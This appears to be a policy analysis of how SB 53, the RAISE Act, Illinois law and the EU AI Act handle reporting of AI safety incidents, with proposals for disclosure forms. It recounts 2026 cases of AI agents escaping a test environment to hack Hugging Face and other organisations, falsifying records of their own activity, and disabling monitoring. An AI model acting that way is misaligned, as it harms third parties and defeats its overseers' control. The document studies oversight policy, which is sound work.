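Applying the rule also requires an estimate of the probability of harm. Regulators can estimate this for a familiar type of drug from the record of similar drugs, but a new technology may have no such record. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of harm at 0.5% and another at 10%. With the values in the first example, requiring review would lose about $0.8 billion if the first group is right and gain about $3.1 billion if the second is. Someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right would choose review.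 That choice would still depend on the two groups' guesses and on an estimate of the size of the harm, which may be just as uncertain.

But lawmakers can require pre-approval for only the products that seem riskier. Imagine 1,000 products, of which ten are harmful. The average chance of harm is 1%, too low to justify reviewing them all under the values in the first example. Suppose a quick, cheap test picks out 100 products, including eight of the ten harmful ones. The chance of harm is 8% in that group and about 0.2% among the other 900. An agency could then review the 100 and require only reports on the rest. It would miss two harmful products, though, and companies would have a reason to design their products to pass the test.

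## What AI developers must report now, and what the reports have yielded

In the United States, a few state laws require frontier AI developers to report, but there is no general federal requirement. The first of these laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual safety audits from 2028. The European Union has required reports from frontier developers since August 2025.

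In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI announced the best-known break-in, although the state of California's view was that its law did not require a report.

### From a federal order to a state law

AI developers briefly had a federal duty to report. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected it from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. The reports went to the government, not the public. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting them every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. He could end the duty without Congress because Congress had never written it into a statute.

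California's legislature had meanwhile passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required outside safety audits, an emergency shutdown and clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. It recommended "trust but verify", under which companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and others check those claims.

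State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rewrote SB 53 along these lines in July 2025, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. That version still included annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Before passing the bill, the legislature made two changes that made a difference within a year. It removed the audits, and it narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused actual harm, as a second California State Assembly analysis noted that September.

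### What developers publish and what they file in confidence

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training. Most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

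The revenue test exempts small companies from some requirements, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up might raise $3 billion, have $100 million in revenue and train a model as capable as any rival's. It would have to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not an assessment of its risks.

| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** (large developers) | Reviewed at least once a year, with any material change published within 30 days | Anyone |
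| **Release report** | By the time the company releases a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
| **Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models** (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| **Critical safety incident report** | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, which may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies |
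| **Warning of imminent death or serious injury from such an incident** | Within 24 hours of discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The safety framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about that risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The risk qualifies only if the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

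A company largely decides what to promise in its framework, but the law then requires it to keep those promises. This gives the company a reason to write the framework vaguely. Suppose one company promises to test every model for sabotage before its staff use it, and another promises to "consider appropriate tests". If neither tests its next model, only the first has clearly broken the law.

A system card can serve as the release report. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. If they do, they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

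A release report is due only when a company makes a model available to outsiders, and lending it to a contractor for testing does not count. The quarterly summaries fill part of this gap by covering models that only the company's own staff use. But companies must only summarise "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and an accompanying set of recommendations for California that a developer can limit what Cal OES learns by assessing this risk less thoroughly.

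The summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists have no right to see them. From January 2027, Cal OES must write an annual report with anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but not face the penalty.

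SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on any investigation. These protections may matter more than the fine, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect a developer, and EPA learned about DuPont's hidden studies only after a lawsuit had opened the company's files.

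### New York, Illinois and the European Union

After amendments that the governor negotiated, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's SB 53, but companies will have 72 hours after discovering an incident to report it, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty for a repeated violation can reach $3 million, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

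Illinois's SB 315 is the first law in the country to require third-party safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California had dropped that requirement. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, so there is no evidence yet on how thorough they will be. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the accountants who audit listed companies.

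The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta refused to sign, describes one way to comply.

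Under the Code, a company sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model before the model goes on sale in the EU. These documents stay largely confidential, though the company must publish summaries if they are needed to manage the risk. The deadline for an incident report depends on the harm: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

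The Commission could not enforce these duties in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California could fine a company that much only by proving several hundred separate violations.

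Governments increasingly agree on the outline of such laws but still disagree about definitions and scope, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026. In July, for example, one definition determined whether California had a right to be notified of the most serious AI incident the industry had yet disclosed.

### The first year of SB 53

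The public cannot yet judge how well developers have met their confidential reporting duties. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page repeats the rule that developers send summaries every three months, but the office does not have to publish any figures before 2027. Even then, its annual report has to cover only incidents, not how many summaries arrived or which companies sent none.

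The public documents are easier to check. Before SB 53, developers could publish a system card late or not at all. Google released a test version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing its model card, xAI waited more than a month to publish one for Grok 4, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1. A large developer that did the same with a frontier model today would risk a penalty.

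The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

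The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices from public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, and Meta and xAI got a D. This second ranking reflects both how much a company discloses and what the experts think of the practices it discloses, so a company that is open about weak safeguards could still do badly. Neither ranking can show what SB 53 achieved until later editions assess the same companies on similar questions.

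A small nonprofit, the Midas Project, has done much of the public checking. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misbehaviour by models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put this model in that category, but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have added the safeguards before release. OpenAI, which wrote the framework itself, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

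Unclear drafting is a weaker explanation for the next accusation, that OpenAI released models without the risk ratings it had promised. In May, the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, which said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that none of its major releases since then had come with these tiers: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations over the year.

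OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied. It had published results under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, which both documents cover, but weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says is not assessed under the older one. OpenAI may have assessed that risk and left the result out of its system cards, or it may not have assessed it at all. Either could be a violation, and an outsider with only the system cards cannot tell which happened.

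The accusations still show that SB 53 has enabled a critic to compare a binding promise with a published report and find a gap, much as readers of water suppliers' reports can see whether a supplier exceeded a limit. Before 2026, a similar gap would have embarrassed OpenAI but would not have broken any law on safety reporting.

California's main legal action against a frontier developer has used older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and, at the end of September, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face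 hack*). The CBS News, Los Angeles Times and Associated Press reports do not mention a claim under SB 53.

One reason may be that the older laws offer the state broader remedies than SB 53, which provides only for a fine. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

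### The Hugging Face attack under California law

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data that other companies share. OpenAI's agents attacked it from 11 to 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents probably were, and told the public the next day.

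SB 53 counts 15 days from the day a developer discovers an incident. If that day was 20 July, a report would have been due on 4 August, so OpenAI's public statement came two weeks before the deadline. Bonta alleges that the company had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were getting out of the test environment. If a court agreed that OpenAI had discovered the problem sooner, the deadline would also move forward. But there is a deadline only if the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

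| Reportable incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| **Someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or is injured** | No death or injury reported |
| **A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm** | No reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| **A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured** | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
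| **A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk** | Arguable |

(A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them has the model.)

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI's, and none of these events triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico.

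The last part of the definition makes this a little less certain. According to the Institute for Law & AI, some agents had falsified records of their own activity, which looks like deception of the developer. The rule excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The lawyer would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the institute thinks a developer cannot judge with confidence. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and outside investigators published their detailed findings.

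In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This may fit the definition better than a break-in at another company does, because it is closer to the conduct the legislature had in mind. Here too, whether the incident was reportable depends on whether the agents used deception and whether the incident showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would be the first to judge both.

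It is also unclear whether the model mainly responsible for the July attack counts as a frontier model. OpenAI used it internally and did not plan to release it. The institute says public data are not enough to determine whether its training exceeded 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model. If it did not, the model's conduct could not count as a critical safety incident, however much damage it caused. As developers learn to train capable models with less computation, a growing number of dangerous models may fall below the threshold. To account for this, SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

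On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests that went back to April. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic reported late, and in any case nobody was reported hurt. But a developer that monitors its agents poorly may discover an incident months later or never, and the deadline won't start until it does. The institute therefore wants the law to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

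No federal rule filled the gap. CNA reported in September that a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule. The SEC's four-day rule for cyber incidents applies only to public companies. State data-breach laws require notice when certain personal information is exposed. A developer that loses control of a model that then attacks another company's computers might therefore not have to report it to anyone.

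### The same attack under EU law

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but Europe's definition is nearly as doubtful as California's, according to the institute's analysis.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI products, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Only harm to property could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers generally read "property" here as physical objects, and the agents did not damage any.

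The Commission has tried to solve this by treating serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents in its guidelines. The Code of Practice takes a similar approach and sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. If OpenAI first knew of its models' involvement on 20 July, the deadline was 25 July. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and their examples could refer to attacks on a model rather than attacks by one. The institute prefers the broader reading because one example is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which is an attack by the model.

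The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the internal model behind most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, during the incident, was also involved. The definition covers harm that a model "directly or indirectly" leads to, so Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the law. If only the internal model had been involved, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

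Two earlier events suggest that this uncertainty matters. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suggests that unclear rules may partly explain this. OpenAI may also have thought the RubyGems incident too small to qualify. In September the company disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with SEC and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It said it had notified the affected organizations.

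A company has less reason to report voluntarily when it expects to be the only one with bad news. Hugging Face had already announced the July breach and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could not have kept the breach secret, though it might have hidden its own part in it. A developer can much more easily stay silent about a failure that no outsider notices, so compulsory reporting is most useful in those cases.

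### Attempts to rewrite the definition

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one in July. It would not clearly cover an agent that disabled the developer's own monitoring, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that evade internal controls.

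The Institute for Law & AI would instead list events that developers must report whether or not anyone is harmed. These include the theft of unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack. Like the rule for chemical spills, the list does not depend on anyone's opinion of the danger. It would also apply to any general-purpose model from a frontier developer, which would avoid the question about 10^26 operations.

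A broader rule would produce more reports, many of them about minor events. Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. If half of them met a new definition, the state would have 40 reports to compare for common causes. But Cal OES would need staff who could tell serious warnings from harmless faults, or it might overlook an important report.

Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend changes by 16 November. They had to consider adding loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). They also had to consider having outside evaluators work inside the laboratories to independently verify the frameworks, release reports and risk assessments that SB 53 already requires. Wiener had said in February that audits might return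 under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, asked for something similar seven months later.

### The dispute over verification

Critics of SB 53 had said from the beginning that it trusts developers too much. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares the law with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections and verification as well as reports, and concludes that SB 53 is not enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient" when companies' own tests show growing risks. Wiener now says that California should have kept his stronger bill, according to *California's first AI safety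 law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53's defenders reply that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write good technical rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence while leaving developers free to improve their methods. Brookings similarly argues for disclosure as a basis for later policy. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favors disclosure over fixed technical requirements, but adds that its value depends on how the state carries out the law and whether it keeps the definition of a frontier model up to date.

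The argument that legislation would freeze standards has some force. OpenAI could publish a new framework in May without waiting for the legislature, whereas Congress took 14 years to make its first major addition to the mortgage data that lenders report. Compulsory tests written for 2025 models might already have missed the danger that appeared in July, when agents cooperated to leave a test environment.

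The claim that SB 53 generates evidence has less support so far. Most of what the public knows about the July attack came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and outside investigators. The quarterly summaries might have contained a warning about the internal model, but Cal OES must restrict access to them. The institute says the law does not authorize the office to share them, so even the Attorney General may have to get the same information from the company. In November, Bonta's office said OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions about such incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

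Singer and colleagues say that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but the statute gives little support for this. The Attorney General can investigate and sue, but Cal OES cannot demand a technical investigation or even a second report after an incident. The Carnegie report itself says California must improve its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Its contributors know the law well, but not all are independent of it. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 policy report, now works at Anthropic, another contributor works at Cal OES, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

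Independent checks don't have to prevent standards from changing. An auditor could test whether a company followed its own framework without deciding what the framework should say. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, an auditor could have asked to see the loss-of-control assessments and established whether they existed. This would not help with a framework that requires too little, because the company could pass the audit by meeting those weak requirements.

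A lawsuit over another statute could weaken all of these reporting laws. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. One of its arguments is that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. A court refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

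The outcome for other laws depends on the test the appeal judges choose. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which few disclosure duties would likely survive. The lower court used an intermediate test, while California argues for a lenient one, under which the law needs only a rational basis. A broad ruling for the company could affect SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. SB 53's published frameworks and release reports look more vulnerable than its confidential filings, because a company can most easily object to compelled speech when it has to address the public.

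## What a useful AI safety report would contain

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but each company largely decides what its summary contains. Readers will struggle to compare these summaries across companies or over time. Mortgage data are useful because every lender fills in the same columns. Anyone designing an AI report has to decide what it contains, when it is due, which companies must file it, and who checks it. American law also limits what the government can make companies say.

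### Models at work inside the company

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what such a report should contain. It focuses on models that do "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models, because a faulty or disloyal model doing these tasks could damage its successors. It includes models that the company also sells. Earlier definitions covered only models that outsiders could not use, so they left out public models that also do much of a developer's research.

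| | What the company would report | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on a few standard tests, and their share of the company's internal computing | Outsiders can see sudden jumps in ability | Rivals learn the company's research strategy and may speed up their own work |
| **Usage** | The models' tasks, how long they work without human direction, and how many of their changes to training an expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how far an error might spread | Rivals learn how the company works |
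| **Safeguards** | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, and tests for deceptive behaviour | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to avoid detection |
| **Governance** | Banned uses, who has access, and how staff report problems | Outsiders can judge the danger from insiders | Companies point to weaker rivals to excuse their own practices |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. That should protect most trade secrets while letting experts examine safeguards closely. For example, David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Supervised access, like the reading rooms for chemical-plant data, would probably suit a few professional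 evaluators better than it suited the public.

Confidentiality does less to ease embarrassment, because a company with weak safeguards may not want even a regulator to know about them. Such a company may also avoid looking for problems it would have to report. Charnock and colleagues argue that finding weaknesses early is in the company's own interest, but DuPont's silence about PFOA shows that managers do not always see it that way.

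The paper sets four priorities for developers that cannot report everything: the behaviour they watch for and how they would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards they use, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the last is a number, and the paper suggests companies might give it only to regulators. If so, the public would get descriptions and almost no figures to compare.

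### Reporting the use of AI to build AI

If AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, progress may speed up while people check less of it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), a plan for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to report confidentially on this automation every three months. They would provide figures that an auditor could check, describe how people oversee the automated work, and disclose any material change within four business days, the usual deadline for Form 8-K. The government would publish only combined figures, once a year.

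DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the group followed this in October with a proposal to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was working out the government's relationship with developers. IFP, a think tank, also wants Congress to require transparency about automated research, but it recommends that companies share information about it publicly.

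The main argument for keeping reports secret is that a company might rush to automate its own research after learning that a rival had done so. Publishing only combined figures may not prevent this when few companies report. If there were three, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other two's combined figure.

The argument for publication is weaker here than for pollution. Factories that saw their competitors' greenhouse gas figures had a clear target, because lower emissions are better. A lower share of automated research is not necessarily safer, since a careful company might automate a great deal and check all of it. The useful figure is how much automated work nobody checks, so a report should give both the amount of automation and the amount of review.

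### A sample form

The form below follows these suggestions. Every developer would fill in the first part in the same way. The company and all the figures are invented.

| Part A: figures | Last quarter | This quarter | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Days that staff used the newest model before its release** | 41 | 63 | Anyone |
| **Share of computing that went to AI research by models** | 22% | 35% | Regulator |
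| **Longest time an agent worked without human approval** | 9 hours | 31 hours | Anyone |
| **Changes to training code** | 40,000 | 120,000 | Regulator |
| **Changes that no human expert reviewed** | 4,000 | 18,000 | Regulator |
| **Monitoring alerts** | 500 | 1,900 | Regulator |
| **Alerts that staff investigated** | 480 | 1,140 | Regulator |
| **Times an agent got past a control** | 3 | 11 | Anyone |
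| **Outside testers' attacks that monitoring caught** | 51 of 60 | 54 of 60 | Regulator |

| Part B: written answers | Who reads it |
|---|---|
| **What can your internal models do that your public ones cannot?** | Regulator, with a public summary |
| **What happened each time an agent got past a control, and what did you change?** | Regulator, with a public summary |
| **Which safeguards did you add, weaken or remove, and who approved this?** | Regulator |
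| **What could you not measure, and why?** | Anyone |

Part A uses counts because percentages can hide a problem. The share of changes that an expert reviewed fell only from 90% to 85%, but the company made three times as many changes, so the number that nobody reviewed rose from 4,000 to 18,000. Staff also fell behind on alerts, investigating 60% of them, down from 96% the quarter before.

The company recorded 11 cases of an agent getting past a control, up from 3. Agents may have behaved worse, or the company may have noticed more cases. In outside tests, monitoring caught 85% of the testers' attacks last quarter and 90% this quarter, so better detection probably explains only a little of the rise. This assumes that the testers' attacks resemble what agents actually do.

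The form needs strict definitions. "Reviewed" could mean that an engineer read every line before the code ran, or that someone glanced at an AI-written summary a week later. Without a common definition, the most careful company might report the worst figure because it used the strictest definition.

A report for customers would need different information. A bipartisan House bill would have the FTC set rules for disclosing training data, the computing power used for training, and a model's purposes and limitations, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*. Those disclosures might help a hospital choose a model, but a regulator would learn little from them about what agents do inside the developer's own network.

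### Every three months, or when something changes

AI models are improving much faster than most of the things companies report on. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time were closer to four months, including those in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), which used a stricter 80% success rate, and in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The latest trend is hard to measure because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours.

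If the horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* months. The table includes the average for 2019 to 2025, about seven months, in case progress slows:

| Time between reports | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| **6 months** | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
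| **12 months** | 3.3 times | 8 times | 17 times |

If the length of task that AI models can manage doubles every four months, a developer's best model might manage a ten-hour task at one annual report and an 80-hour task, or two working weeks, by the next. Safeguards that suited the first model may not suit the second, although being able to do longer tasks does not by itself make a model dangerous. A quarterly report would cover a much smaller change. It would still be a little out of date, since its oldest news would be four months old on arrival if companies had a month to prepare it.

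A law could instead require a report whenever a model's abilities change by a set amount, such as a doubling of its time horizon. Companies would then file more often when progress was faster. But companies usually run the tests themselves, so they could delay a report by delaying a test. A safer rule would require tests on fixed dates and an extra report if the results show a change of that size.

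Charnock and colleagues propose that a company report every 90 days or after any significant change in how it uses its models, whichever comes first. They cite a suggestion that a change should count as significant if it undermines the company's previous argument that the model was safe. If nothing important had changed, the quarterly report could be short and mostly refer to the last one. This would save work, but it leaves the company to decide what is significant, as Item 1.05 does for cyber incidents. Requiring reports after events that anyone could date, such as the first time an agent works for more than 24 hours without approval, would leave less room for argument.

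### The company or the model

Whether a state AI law in the United States applies depends mainly on how much computing power went into training a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing coverage on the company instead. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

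They argue that training computation has become a poor guide to a model's abilities. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it had more computing power to work through a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. What counts as training is also unclear. Regulators would have to decide, for example, whether to include the computation that another model used to produce the training data, or the computation used in a failed training run that engineers restarted.

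Some dangers also come from the company as a whole. It might fail to stop a spy from stealing a valuable training method, or it might combine a capable agent with a weaker model that knows a lot about viruses. A rule that required each model to be examined separately could miss both dangers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each product. A bank can make a sound product risky overnight by managing it badly, so regulators supervise the bank. AI is closer to banking in this respect, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

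The main weakness is that a small company can build something dangerous. A hypothetical start-up has $100 million in revenue and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, including $400 million on training. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A hypothetical specialist firm spends $60 million a year and has used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that is very good at designing viruses.

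| Rule | Start-up | Specialist firm |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53:** a model above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Only the lighter duties | Not covered |
| **Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample:** more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research | Covered | Not covered |
| **Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan:** a model of at least 10^26 operations and at least $100 million a year on training | Covered | Not covered |
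| **Anthropic's framework:** a very large model, and either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion on AI research | Covered | Not covered |

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the details of Anthropic's framework, which was published in June and later became the basis of a draft federal bill. Counting research spending covers the start-up that SB 53 mostly exempts. None of the four rules covers the specialist firm, though the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations probably would. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers.

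Companies might also split themselves up to stay below a spending limit, but courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. There are so few developers at the frontier that such a split would be easy to spot.

A company-based rule could also have avoided the question of whether OpenAI's internal model in the Hugging Face attack had passed 10^26 operations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) similarly argues for covering developers, because a system's abilities depend on its software and computing power as well as the underlying model. The best rule for now may be to cover any company that passes either a spending test or a computation test, and require it to report on everything it uses internally.

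### Reporting to investors

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the existing reporting system for listed companies to AI. Companies would report material AI incidents under a new item on Form 8-K, modelled on the one for cybersecurity incidents, and their annual reports would include a section on how they use AI and manage its risks. The paper's examples of incidents include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on.

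Researchers collected 7,856 Forms 8-K about AI, filed between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model rated about two-thirds of those with enough text as positive. Most concerned new contracts, financial results or other commercial news, and few discussed safety. This suggests that companies readily report good news about AI, but it does not show how much bad news they left out.

The SEC has experienced staff, a public database and the power to punish false statements. But its usual test for disclosure is whether a reasonable investor would care, and investors may lose little when a model harms other people. Suppose a developer finds a 0.1% chance that its model will cause $100 billion of damage, and expects to pay for only a tenth of it. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's share is $10 million, which would hardly matter to investors if the company earns $5 billion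 a year. A two-day chatbot outage that endangers nobody might cost the company more and be easier to call material.

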